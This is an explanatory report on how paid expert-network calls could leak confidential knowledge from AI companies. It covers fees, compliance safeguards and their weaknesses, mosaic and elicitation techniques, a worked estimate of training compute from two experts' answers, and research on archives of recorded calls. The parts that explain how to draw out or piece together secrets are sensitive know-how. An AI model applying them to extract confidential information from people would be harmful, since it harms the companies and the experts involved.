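# Paid expert-network calls as a way to obtain confidential knowledge about AI companies

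## How a paid expert call works

An expert network is a firm that finds people with industry knowledge and arranges for clients to consult them for a fee. Its main product is the expert call, a phone or video consultation that usually lasts about an hour. The expert is paid to answer questions and is often a current or former employee, supplier or customer of the company the client wants to understand. AI companies publish little of what they know about how they train their models, what hardware they have on order or what they will release next. Their staff and suppliers know some of this, and an expert call lets an outsider question them directly.

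Expert networks grew out of publishing. Two law graduates founded Gerson Lehrman Group, now GLG, in 1998 to produce industry guides for fund managers. *Insight Inc*, by the journalist Peter Wilson (2022), reports that they soon noticed their readers were more interested in talking to the people GLG's researchers had interviewed than in the guides. Hedge funds were the early customers. Joe Kim, who joined the rival network AlphaSights in its first years, described the pitch to Asplund in *Joe Kim, CEO of Office Hours, on the end of crowdwork*: a fund about to bet millions on a company could speak the next day to someone who worked with the thing in question. AlphaSights then taught private equity firms to buy calls, and consultancies learned to do so from private equity.

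A hedge fund uses calls to test an investment idea before it trades, for example by asking distributors how a product is selling. A private equity firm uses them to understand a business in the few weeks before it bids, and a consultancy often does the same work on a bidder's behalf. Corporations ask about new markets, possible acquisitions and what customers think of a product. GLG's clients included seven of the ten largest technology firms, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), filed for a planned share offering, so some buyers compete with one another.

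In *Who uses expert networks?*, Max Friberg estimates that expert networks have about 11,200 client firms in 2026. Corporations make up roughly 47% of clients but only 12% of spending. Consultancies make up 9% of clients and 46% of spending, and investors account for most of the rest. Friberg runs Inex One, a marketplace that resells calls from many networks, and his count is less certain than it looks. According to *Expert Network Client Mapping* (Friberg, 2026), he added up the client numbers that networks advertise, filled the gaps with estimates, and then scaled the total down because many clients use several networks at once. He suspects that one large network's figure includes every contract it has ever held.

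### From the brief to the follow-up

A call starts with an email from the client to the network. *Expert Networks & Commoditised 1-1s*, an account by In Practise, a firm that competes with the big networks, describes a typical request, in which the client asks to speak to former executives of a certain company about a certain subject. Often the client adds little else. At this stage the network knows who is asking and what about, the client doesn't yet have any experts' names, and the future expert doesn't know about the request. A consultancy may be asking on behalf of its own customer, whom the brief need not name.

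Junior staff at the network then search its database and LinkedIn (in China, WeChat as well), often for former vice-presidents or directors of the company in the brief. GLG had about a million people on file in 2021, and Inex One's *GLG* profile gives more than 1.2 million for 2026. Many of the people whom networks approach have never thought of themselves as experts. Kim recalled that much of the early work was persuading them that the offer to pay for their time was not a scam.

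The network then sends candidates an invitation with screening questions, which establish what they have worked on and whether they have a conflict of interest. GLG put more than a million such questions to its experts in 2020 and collected about ten million answers, which it keeps and searches when later requests arrive. The client reads each candidate's biography and answers, then chooses whom to speak to. The expert is told the topic, but the client may be undisclosed, in which case the expert cannot tell whether the information will go to a pension fund or to a direct competitor of a former employer.

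Confidential information can leak even at this early stage. In the same filing, GLG concedes that invitations have sometimes revealed confidential information about clients. It also says that experts sometimes include confidential information in their replies, and that its employees may pass this on to clients against company policy. A safeguard that covers only the call would therefore miss leaks in the written exchange before it.

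Before consulting, the expert has to accept the network's terms. According to GLG's compliance page, its experts sign these terms again every year. They declare that they have read their employment and other agreements and are free to consult. They also promise not to give clients confidential information and to end any call that turns to matters they cannot discuss. Each year they complete an online tutorial on what counts as confidential, with different versions for different industries.

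The client and the expert then talk. GLG does not take part, but it offers recording, transcription and translation. It now also sells calls in which an AI system asks the questions. The client can change direction in response to the expert's answers, which GLG advertises as an advantage over a fixed questionnaire. The conversation can therefore move beyond the topic in the invitation.

Wilson's feature gives an example of the demand for calls when a company is in trouble. Mitchel Harad had run consumer marketing at LendingClub, an online lender in San Francisco, before he moved to Australia. When LendingClub fell into crisis in May 2016, hedge funds and other investors found him through the networks. He took 20 one-hour calls during a family beach weekend, at an average of $500 each.

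After the call, the network pays the expert. GLG pays an hourly rate, prorated by the minute. The client may download a transcript, share it with colleagues, book the same expert again or commission a survey to check what it has heard. GLG currently offers hedge funds AI tools that identify themes across several sources and trace each finding to the expert who supplied it. By the end, the client may know a good deal about the expert, while the expert may have learned little about the client beyond what they could infer from its questions. The network also has a fuller profile of the expert to match against the next request.

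### Size and fees

GLG estimated the industry's 2020 revenue at just over $1.5 billion. Inex One (2025) put 2024 revenue above $2.5 billion, up 9% from 2023, and Inex One's *Research insights* gives $3 billion for 2025. Inex One sells calls, and most networks are private and publish no accounts, so its figures are best read as an order of magnitude. More than 120 networks are active, though Friberg estimates that eleven firms earn nearly 90% of the revenue. Besides GLG and AlphaSights, the larger networks include Guidepoint, Third Bridge and the Chinese firm Capvision.

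Clients usually pay $1,000 to $1,400 an hour, according to *Expert Network Pricing* (Friberg, 2026), and the expert typically gets $200 to $500 of that. If experts' pay rises with the price of the call, their share ranges from 20% to about 36%. GLG's accounts fit that range. In 2020 its direct costs, mostly payments to experts, were $155.5 million, or 26% of its $589.1 million revenue. Traditional networks sell calls in advance as credits. A new client often buys $50,000 to $100,000 worth a year, and a call with an expert the network classes as premium may use two or more credits. Some transcript libraries, which sell subscriptions to searchable archives of past calls, charge less for the call itself because they can resell the transcript.

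Rare knowledge costs far more. An unnamed industry source told Wilson of a client who paid $30,000 for a phone call with a former top engineer at Google. This is one person's recollection of a single deal, but it gives some idea of what a buyer might offer for technical knowledge that few people have.

### What the rules are meant to protect

Material non-public information, or MNPI, is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade a security. For example, a sales manager at a listed chip maker passes on MNPI by telling a hedge fund, a week before the quarterly results, that the company's largest customer has halved its orders.

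A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exact mix of data a company trains its models on could qualify if only a few employees can see it and all of them have signed confidentiality agreements.

A mosaic is a conclusion drawn from many facts that each seem harmless alone. For example, a client might learn from a former recruiter when a team doubled in size and from a supplier when a batch of servers arrived, then work out a launch date that neither mentioned.

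Elicitation means drawing out protected information through seemingly ordinary conversation. A caller might confidently state a wrong figure and wait for the expert to correct it.

### Safeguards and the expert's word

Networks and their clients use a fairly standard set of controls, some of which depend much more than others on the expert telling the truth.

| Safeguard | How it works | How far it relies on the expert's honesty |
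|---|---|---|
| Ban on discussing a current employer | The network keeps employees off projects about their own company | Partly: the network can check the stated job, but the expert has to stop a call that drifts |
| Waiting period after leaving a job | The network or client turns away people who left the company too recently | Partly: the leaving date comes from the expert, though a public profile may confirm it |
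| Restricted list | The network or client blocks certain companies, topics or people | Little, provided the expert has named the right employer |
| Permission to consult | The expert confirms that his or her contract allows outside work | Almost entirely, for a single call |
| Confidentiality promise and training | The expert signs terms and takes a yearly tutorial | Entirely |
| Client approval | The client's compliance staff review the expert before the call | Largely: they read the expert's own answers |
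| Monitored call | A compliance officer listens, or the client keeps a recording | Least, if the listener can recognise a secret |

For an ordinary one-hour call, GLG accepts the expert's own confirmation that they have permission to consult, so the employer may never hear of it. GLG asks most employed experts for their employer's written consent when the work is written, in-depth or ongoing. It also keeps a database of employers' wishes, but employers have to tell GLG what they want first.

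Former employers get less protection than current ones. GLG's compliance page lists no fixed waiting period for former employees, although clients can set rules for particular groups of experts and require advance approval of calls. An anonymous expert from the pharmaceutical industry told Wilson that they enjoyed correcting callers' views of previous employers, and had occasionally settled an old grudge by revealing that managers had misrepresented results. Former employees can therefore have motives for talking that a yearly tutorial will not remove, though nothing in this account shows a breach of the law.

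Monitoring is the only control on the conversation itself, and it is patchy. Brian Wallins, an analyst at the research firm Staffing Industry Analysts, told Wilson that once two people are speaking "there's no way of really tracking what's being discussed". A recording helps only if somebody reviews it, and even then a hedge fund's compliance officer may catch a remark about next quarter's sales but miss an unpublished engineering detail. A mosaic is even harder to police, because the expert may not break a promise with any single answer.

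Some incentives discourage disclosure. If experts end a call over a compliance problem and report it, GLG pays them for the time they set aside, so an honest expert doesn't lose that pay by hanging up. Investors also have reason to be careful, since a fund that receives material non-public information may have to stop trading the stock and discard its research. That risk is less of a deterrent to a corporation or consultancy that has no shares to trade and only wants to know how a competitor does something.

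GLG, the largest network, does not claim that the controls always work. It says in its filing that inadvertent disclosures of trade secrets and other confidential information "do occur on occasion", and that experts sometimes share information with clients that might be MNPI. Companies write such passages to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one gives no numbers, but GLG still acknowledges that leaks happen in ordinary business without anyone intending to steal.

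### The industry's case

The networks answer that the great majority of calls are lawful and useful, and a good deal supports this. Most clients' questions are about the size of a market, how customers choose between products or why one supplier beats another, and a knowledgeable person can discuss all of these without breaking a confidence. GLG's charitable programme connected a chemical engineer with a non-profit that installs earthen floors in Rwanda, and he helped it make a less toxic varnish. Of GLG's 25 largest clients in 2021, 22 had been with it for more than a decade. Harad, after more than 200 calls, told Wilson that nobody had ever pressed him when he declined to answer a question.

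GLG counted over 4.4 million interactions between experts and clients from 2003 to 2021, and its filing describes one client who went to prison for insider trading on information from a GLG expert. Comparing these figures somewhat understates improper disclosure, because prosecutors must notice and prove a disclosure to win a conviction, and a leaked engineering method produces no suspicious trade for them to notice. But many clients may not be seeking secrets. A commentary that Zawya carried at the time of the filing argued that large institutions use GLG partly to show that they did their homework, which makes the service "more of a protective hedge than a sharp edge". Some calls also yield very little information. Auren Hoffman, who runs the data company SafeGraph, complained that GLG had found four supposed customers of his firm for an investor studying it, but two were its smallest accounts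 and the other two were not customers.

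## What expert calls could reveal about an AI company

Much of what an AI company keeps private could be explained in an hour's conversation. This is an inference from the kind of information involved and who holds it. It doesn't show that any expert has disclosed such information, or how often.

Clients could ask experts about much that AI companies don't disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute (the total calculations used to train a model) and what happens once people start using the model. Part of the fall may be due to the 2025 edition's new criteria and its addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But AI21 Labs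 gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

### What fits into a conversation

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. There are too many of them to dictate on a call. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, called parameters. Reading them out at one a second would take almost 89,000 years. Code is much smaller, but a complete training pipeline can still run to tens of thousands of lines. A former engineer could explain how the pipeline works and which parts gave trouble, but the client would still have to write the code.

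*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, examines how AI companies could lose the techniques and know-how that improve their systems. Some of these take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even something as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The study found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

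An idea is less immediately useful than a set of weights, because the recipient needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that learned the technique before publication would not have gained a product to sell, but it could have made each of its later models easier to use.

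An expert call can be useful even if the expert never explains a method. Researchers publish far more proposals than any company can afford to test on a large model, so if a former employee mentions that their old team tested one and kept it, the client learns where to spend its own effort.

### The kinds of unpublished knowledge

Lawyers who advise AI companies count code, model architectures, training data, optimisation methods and deployment strategies among the companies' trade secrets (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*). Expert-network clients may also want non-technical facts, such as when a product will launch or how much cash a company has left. The shelf lives below are rough judgements.

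| Kind of knowledge | Can an expert convey it in speech? | How fast it goes stale | Who outside the company may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity and suppliers | Yes: a few numbers, places and dates | Within months, as new chips arrive; long contracts last longer | Chip makers, server builders, data-centre operators, power companies |
| Training methods | The idea, yes; the full implementation, no | Anywhere from weeks to years, depending on when others find it | Former researchers, including those now at rivals |
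| Data sources | Names, prices and types of data, yes; the data, no | Slowly for licences, faster for the mix in a given model | Data sellers, and contractors who write or grade examples |
| Failed experiments | Yes, often in a sentence | Slowly, unless a larger model makes the idea work | Former researchers and few others |
| Release plans | Yes: a product and a date | On release day, or sooner if plans change | Large customers, cloud partners, outside testers |
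| Finances | Yes, for the main figures | Within a quarter or a funding round | Investors, lenders, large suppliers |
| Staffing | Yes | Within months | Recruiters, former staff, rivals who are hiring |
| Security practice | In outline | When the company changes its systems; habits last longer | Security vendors, auditors, former staff |

AI companies have sometimes kept release plans secret long enough for advance knowledge of them to be quite valuable. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck notes that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. He argues that such long gaps are now rarer because competition pushes companies to release sooner.

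Expert calls could reveal which experiments failed, a kind of information that is easy to overlook. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the earlier research and trial runs. A competitor that knows which trials failed can skip some of its own. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up one kind of training, reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, would not bring enormous gains. But negative results can also mislead, because the expert may have misunderstood why an experiment failed, or the team may have given up on a method that works in a bigger model.

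Financial figures spread furthest beyond the people who build the models. Drew's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029. That forecast reached the press along with other figures the company had given investors. Outsiders can also estimate financial figures with some success. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, published more accurate revenue figures for Anthropic than others did. The firm is judging its own work, but its claim suggests that a client who pays for a financial figure may be buying something available from a newspaper or a research subscription.

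### The people around the company

Current researchers see only part of their company. Someone who designs training runs, for example, may never have seen a chip contract. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge closes somewhat more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows. Expert networks also generally keep employees off projects about their own employer, so clients have reason to consult people other than current researchers.

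Former staff are the closest substitute. Someone who left six months ago has probably lost track of release dates but still remembers which experiments failed and how the company chose its suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such people may not realise that something they regard as ordinary professional experience is a protected secret. The study's roughly 20 experts judged leaks through former employees feasible even for the weakest attackers in its scheme, who have a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, roughly the price of one expert call. This rating concerns what is possible and does not measure how many former employees have talked.

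Different suppliers know different parts of an AI company's computing plans. A company that installs servers has to know how many are coming, where they will go and when they must be running, and a data-centre operator has to know how much power its tenant will draw. A sales manager at either could know more about the AI company's computing capacity than most of its own researchers do.

Data contractors see what a company wants its next model to learn. Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour this way, about the same as an expert call pays. A single contractor sees only a small batch of tasks, but several from different professions could show which subjects the company is spending money on. They may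 also remember the grading instructions. Wan and colleagues want companies to disclose the instructions they give data workers.

Large customers know what they pay and how often the service breaks down, and they may hear about new products early so that they can prepare. They know much less about how the company trains its models.

Research on other industries gives some support to this picture. The economist Fadeev, of Duke University, presents evidence that knowledge passes between firms mainly through their business relationships, rather than spreading by itself, as if "in the air", as economists have often assumed. He describes firms deliberately sharing knowledge with firms they have chosen to work with. An expert call could give an outsider access to what is shared within such a relationship. A ban on discussing one's own employer wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a data-centre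 manager who talks about a tenant is discussing a customer. The manager may well owe that customer confidentiality, but the duty only helps if the manager knows about it and remembers it during the call.

### Estimating a training run from two answers

A client can combine such pieces into a mosaic. Suppose an investor wants to know how much computation went into a company's newest model. The calculation is simple:

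training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, here an invented 10¹⁵ operations per second. The investor starts with only rough guesses about the other three quantities. Then a hardware supplier indicates that the company had between 50,000 and 60,000 chips on the site, and a former employee recalls that training took a little over three months.

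| | Before the calls | After two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000–100,000 | 50,000–60,000 |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 30–50% |
| Training time | 60–120 days | 90–100 days |
| Lowest estimate (operations) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Highest estimate (operations) | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Highest divided by lowest | About 17 | About 2.2 |

Before the calls, the highest estimate of training compute was about 17 times the lowest. This is the product of the uncertainty in chip count (a factor of 5), utilisation (1.67) and training time (2). The two answers cut the factor for chips to 1.2 and the factor for time to 1.11. The range for utilisation hasn't changed and now accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. Neither expert gave a figure for training compute or needed to know it.

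The estimate can lead to others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a standard approximation in which training compute equals 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. If a third source put the invented model at one trillion parameters, the investor could work out that it had learned from roughly 19 to 43 trillion tokens. (In a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.)

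Training compute is also a rough indicator of how good the model will be. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.79, which slightly more than doubles the odds of a correct answer. If a model would score 50% with compute at the bottom of the investor's range, the top of the range would imply a score of about 72% before the calls and about 57% after them.

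That precision is partly illusory. The same researchers found that, among models from the same developer, the most efficient tenth used their compute at least 41 times more efficiently than the least efficient tenth, so even an exact compute figure would leave a wide range of possible scores. The inputs may also be wrong, because some of the chips may have been serving customers or training another model, and two experts who seem to agree may both be repeating a rumour. A narrow range based on a wrong answer is worse than a wide one because the investor is more likely to trust it.

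### How much inside knowledge is worth

Some people who follow AI companies closely think this information is worth rather little. They point out that the companies still publish some research, release their models quickly and keep losing staff to one another, so secrets don't last. Buck asked how far into the future he would have to see for that to be as useful to him as the information he would get from a job at a leading AI company. He guessed 2.5 months, which was close to the median answer of the company staff he asked. He said he was unsure of his guess and wanted somebody to run a proper survey.

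Open-weight models, which anyone can download, support the low figure. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If outsiders with less computing power can catch up that fast, the closed companies can't have many decisive secret techniques. The lag is longer for some abilities. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI Security Institute. But these lags understate the gap in know-how. The developers of open models have probably trained them partly on the answers of closed models, as Buck himself says, and a company can copy a rival's results this way without learning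 how the rival got them.

Mertens and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Among the most capable models, they attribute 80–90% of differences in performance to training compute, which leaves limited room for secret methods. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Secret techniques may explain part of that advantage, but the estimate also includes the effects of good data and skilled engineering, and an expert can't teach engineering skill in an hour. If compute matters most for the top models, the number of chips a company has on order may be more revealing than its training methods, and suppliers know that number.

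Buck also judged inside knowledge by how much it would help him make AI safer, which is not what most clients of expert networks want it for. By that standard, he ranked algorithms and architecture as the least important kind, but a competitor might well rank them first. He also talks to company researchers all the time, and some have told him things that looked like leaks of important secrets. A fund manager or a foreign manufacturer without such contacts starts out knowing less and could gain more from a single conversation.

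A 2.5-month lead is also worth a substantial amount of money. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer with 2.5 months of extra progress in algorithms would need about a fifth less compute. That would save about $20 million on a hypothetical $100 million training run, while a call costs little more than $1,000. No single call would deliver the whole lead, and Buck's figure covers much more than algorithms, but even a small part of the saving would pay for many calls.

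Staff who change jobs spread knowledge unevenly. In the forum discussion of Buck's essay, one commenter wrote that companies have kept many trade secrets from public research, and that far more knowledge passes between the leading companies than from them to open-source developers. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with how close open models are to the leading ones, and wondered whether the secrets don't matter much. If the description is right, investors, smaller developers and companies abroad would gain more from expert calls than a leading AI company would, since it can hire the people it wants to hear from.

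Other people have put the value much higher. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay on the race to build advanced AI, said that the theft of key algorithmic secrets or model weights could cancel out America's investment in the technology. The companies' hiring suggests that they worry too. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites counts of job openings from the data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic had 33 openings for work on insider threats in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, and OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22 in a year. These jobs also cover hacking, theft of files and compromised suppliers, so the numbers are weak evidence of how valuable the information from an expert call might be.

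The low estimate seems to hold for some kinds of knowledge but not others. Quick releases make launch dates and early impressions of a model less valuable, but they reveal little about suppliers, data contracts or failed experiments. Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink for now, then perhaps grow sharply if one company pulls ahead and no longer needs to release its best models. Faster progress would also make former employees' knowledge outdated sooner, giving clients more reason to seek suppliers and contractors who still work with the company.

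## What studies and archives of recorded calls show

Some networks record their calls and keep the transcripts, and economists have begun to use these archives to study what clients ask and what those clients do next. The economists mostly study how investors choose companies, so they don't test whether experts gave away secrets. Their work is still the best evidence of what people discuss in ordinary calls, many of which are about technology companies.

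### What early-stage investors ask

Lyonnet, Shams and Zhang analysed about 6,800 calls between investors and industry experts in *What Do Early Stage Investors Ask?* (2024), which they presented at a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. One large expert network gave them 8,382 transcripts from its library, covering 2,363 companies between January 2017 and January 2022. They kept the calls about companies they could find in a database of private investment deals.

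GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, classified the transcripts. It first proposed general topics from a sample of transcripts, then merged those that overlapped, which left 40. Finally, it assigned topics to every transcript and scored how favourable the discussion of each one was, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), with a quotation to support each choice.

"Technology integration strategy" and competitive analysis together made up roughly half of the discussion. The first topic covers how organisations adopt technology and plan their IT systems, so it is less close to engineering secrets than its name suggests. It would include a customer explaining whether a product worked with its existing software.

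| Expert | Share of calls | Main subjects | Rise in the chance of a deal next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 43% | Technology integration (about 45%), winning and keeping customers (20%) | 16 percentage points |
| Industry consultant | 25% | The widest spread, with more on healthcare and risk | 7 points |
| Former executive | 18% | Competitors (about 30%), technology integration (15%), business strategy (15%) | 9 points |
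| Competitor | 9% | Technology integration (about 40%), other competitors (20%) | 11 points |

These topics don't show how technical the calls became, because the researchers instructed the model to "avoid overly technical details" when it proposed them. If a former engineer had described an unpublished method, the model would probably have put the call under a broad topic such as product development.

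In any given quarter, the average company had a 7.9% chance of completing a deal. In the quarter after a call, the chance was 11 percentage points higher. The odds of a deal were 15% higher when the expert spoke favourably about technology integration, and 16% higher when the expert spoke favourably about customers. For the average company, either difference would mean a chance of about 9% instead of 7.9%. Competitive analysis barely predicted whether a deal would follow, although investors spent a lot of time on it. They may have used it to decide what price to offer rather than whether to invest.

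The link between calls and deals was stronger for younger companies, which investors have less other information about. But investors often arrange calls because they are already considering a deal, so a call may only be a sign that a deal is under way. The data also show which company each call was about but not which investor made it, and the company's next deal may have involved a different investor. Lyonnet and colleagues mark their paper as preliminary and incomplete. The calls in their data end ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so they miss most of the recent rush to invest in AI.

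### Whether calls predict deals and trades

*Expert Networks as Information Intermediaries in Private Capital Markets* (Liu, Merkley and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger archive of 84,094 transcripts from January 2018 to June 2024. More than half of the calls were about private companies. The paper's description of the data doesn't name the platform, but one variable is called "High-Tegus Lead Deal", which suggests that it was the network Tegus.

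A private company in the sample had a 4.8% chance of completing a deal in any month. A call in the previous six months increased that chance by 2.9 percentage points, or about 60%. Deals that followed a call also raised 73% more money, although investors have more reason to do research before a large investment.

Two further tests suggest that investors used what they heard. Positive answers from experts predicted deals even after the researchers accounted for the tone of the investors' questions. The tone of a call also predicted deals led by investors who probably used the platform, but not deals led by others. The researchers had to infer who used it because the network hid its clients' identities.

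Calls predicted deals less well when the company had a lot of press coverage. If the same holds in AI, an investor would learn less from a call about a famous developer than from one about an obscure supplier.

The main evidence on listed companies is *Expert Network Calls* (Cao, Green and colleagues, 2022). They found that a high volume of calls about a company came before hedge funds sold its shares, more investors bet on a fall in its price, and the company performed poorly. Calls had no comparable link with good news. The 2024 version adds that the evidence is stronger when the calls are more negative. Cao and colleagues conclude that experts help investors understand complicated bad news. Liu and colleagues describe the paper as evidence that hedge funds with access to calls earn abnormal returns, which is a stronger claim than Cao and colleagues make in their abstract.

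The same pattern would appear in these data whether a fund sold after hearing a leaked sales figure or a customer's honest opinion that a product is poor.

In *When Experts Speak*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) used calls from 2017 to 2024 to predict which of 4,210 startups would succeed, meaning that they went public, found a buyer or raised outside money. Their model scored 0.590 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's picks that succeeded with the share of all successes it found. The best competing method for long texts scored 0.553. About half of their model's picks succeeded. They also report a 15% improvement in return on investment, calculated from average valuations rather than from investors' actual returns.

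The model did better with more calls, scoring 0.541 when it used only the first call about each company and 0.590 when it used them all. This fits the mosaic idea that pieces of information reveal more when combined, though the researchers were predicting business success, not reconstructing anything secret.

In the same paper, a simple model given only the number of calls investors had made about a startup scored 0.489, and the same kind of model given the startup's basic facts instead scored 0.490. The number of calls was therefore about as informative as the startup's public profile, regardless of what the experts said. This result is less prominent in the paper, but it may matter more to a company that outsiders are investigating.

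### Calls about AI companies

AI is a common subject in these archives. In the calls that Chai and colleagues studied, the most frequent topics were platforms for building AI models, data preparation, uses of AI in particular industries, and competition among AI vendors. Lyonnet and colleagues list no AI topic in their top ten. This may be partly because their archive ends earlier and partly because they told the model to remove industry-specific details when it merged topics.

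Chai and colleagues also publish ten short excerpts, with "ABC" in place of company names. In one, a customer praises a product for having a lot of AI built in and a good dashboard for setting rules. In another, a consultant talks about batteries that could store 50% to 100% more energy than today's. In a third, a former executive says that a shortage of skilled people forced the company to compromise, and that it did not always hire the best. This remark is the closest to inside information, and a company might not want an investor to hear it, but it is a general opinion about staff and doesn't look like a trade secret. None of the other excerpts contains an obvious secret.

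The researchers chose these excerpts to illustrate positive and negative opinions, and cut them heavily. Without the names, the excerpts can't show what experts have said about OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia. Both papers report results by industry and type of expert, not by company, so the results don't show this either.

Archived calls also can't show how often experts disclose secrets elsewhere. The network screens the experts and reviews the transcripts before anyone else reads them. Experts have reason to be careful when they know the network will record and resell their words, and clients looking for secrets may prefer unrecorded calls for the same reason. We would therefore expect a clean archive whether improper disclosure in unrecorded calls is common or rare.

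### How a library spreads what an expert says

Tegus made its money by selling subscriptions that gave many clients access to the same call transcripts, at about $25,000 for a single user. One of its former engineering leaders told Asplund, in *Engineering leader at Tegus on building a data platform for expert interviews*, that the company charged clients only $300 to $400 a call, roughly what it paid the expert.

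AlphaSense, which sells research software to investors and companies, later bought Tegus. In August 2025, AlphaSense (2025) said the library held more than 200,000 transcripts covering 25,000 companies. Chris Ackerson, a senior vice-president there, said in a 2026 podcast that it held over 300,000 interviews and was adding more than 25,000 a quarter. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn transcribed the podcast.

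AlphaSense waits 14 days before it shows subscribers the transcript of a call about a listed company and 90 days for a private one, and the client who commissioned the call can pay for a longer delay. A call about Nvidia could therefore reach subscribers within about two weeks, while one about a privately owned AI developer would take three months. That is slightly longer than the 2.5 months that Buck guessed inside knowledge is worth, though facts about suppliers and failed experiments can stay useful for longer.

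Compliance staff also review the transcripts. AlphaSense said in 2025 that it had more than 75 people working on compliance. If 75 people split 25,000 transcripts a quarter equally, each would check about five every working day. That is manageable, especially with software doing a first check, but it leaves little time to find out whether a remark about chip utilisation was already public. A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time may also miss a mosaic, in which remarks from several transcripts together reveal something that none reveals alone.

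If a secret gets past the reviewers, it reaches far more people than it would in an ordinary call. AlphaSense says thousands of firms use the library, and any of them could find the passage without knowing the expert or having thought of the question. Tegus also worked on tagging every company mentioned in a call, so that a search for one company would find calls mainly about another. With such tags, a subscriber researching an AI company would find a data-centre manager's passing comment about it. The subscriber could then combine it with a former employee's comment from a different call, without paying for either call.

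People may not have to read the transcripts to use them. Cousins's *Expert networks for quants* describes how systematic investors, who trade using computer models, use transcripts as a source of text data. AlphaSense sells an AI tool that summarises findings across its whole library. Deleting a transcript after a complaint would not remove its information from notes, summaries or trading models that subscribers had already made.

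A library can also reveal what clients want to know. In Sacra's *Frequent question extraction powers Tegus*, a vice-president at Tegus said AI had been very effective at finding the most frequently asked questions about specific companies. If several investors suddenly asked about the same supplier, other subscribers might guess that something was happening at that supplier.

The archive does have one advantage for a company worried about leaks, because it leaves searchable evidence that an unrecorded call would not. A company with a subscription can search for its own name, find a suspicious passage and ask the network to investigate.

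### AI interviewers

AlphaSense launched an AI interviewer in August 2025. At first the company used it for "channel checks", routine interviews about an industry's prices, supply and demand. Since 2026 clients have also been able to order AI-led calls for their own research. GLG (2026) announced an enhanced version of its own AI-moderated calls in August of that year.

On AlphaSense's service, the client chooses the experts and agrees on five to ten topics for each type of expert. An AI system then phones each expert, reads a compliance notice that the expert can't skip, and asks questions. It can follow up on an interesting answer or change the subject. The client can't listen in, but usually receives a transcript within 24 hours, after automated and human compliance checks.

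Ackerson said that a client who would once have made five calls can now have the AI make 20, 30 or 50. Each call has the same price as one with a human interviewer, so the AI mainly saves the client time. At the old Tegus price of $300 to $400, plus the $75 that AlphaSense charges for transcription, 50 one-hour calls would cost between $18,750 and $23,750. Ackerson also said that the AI now interviews at least as well as the company's best analysts. That is a vendor's assessment of its own product, but even a mediocre interviewer could collect many small facts in 50 calls.

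AlphaSense argues that AI interviewers can reduce clients' exposure to MNPI. It tells the AI to avoid confidential subjects, and because nobody from the client is on the line, the compliance team can check the transcript before the client sees it. This is an advantage over an ordinary call, in which the client hears a disclosure as soon as the expert makes it. However, AlphaSense gives no figures on how often either kind of call produces MNPI. It will also give clients the raw audio if their own compliance team agrees, and if nobody has edited that audio, the client could hear what the reviewers removed from the transcript.

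The argument is also mainly about protecting investors. An AI company has a different problem, because once the expert explains a secret method to the interviewer, the network has a recording of it. Reviewers looking for information that could move a share price may not recognise the method as secret, particularly if the company has no listed shares.

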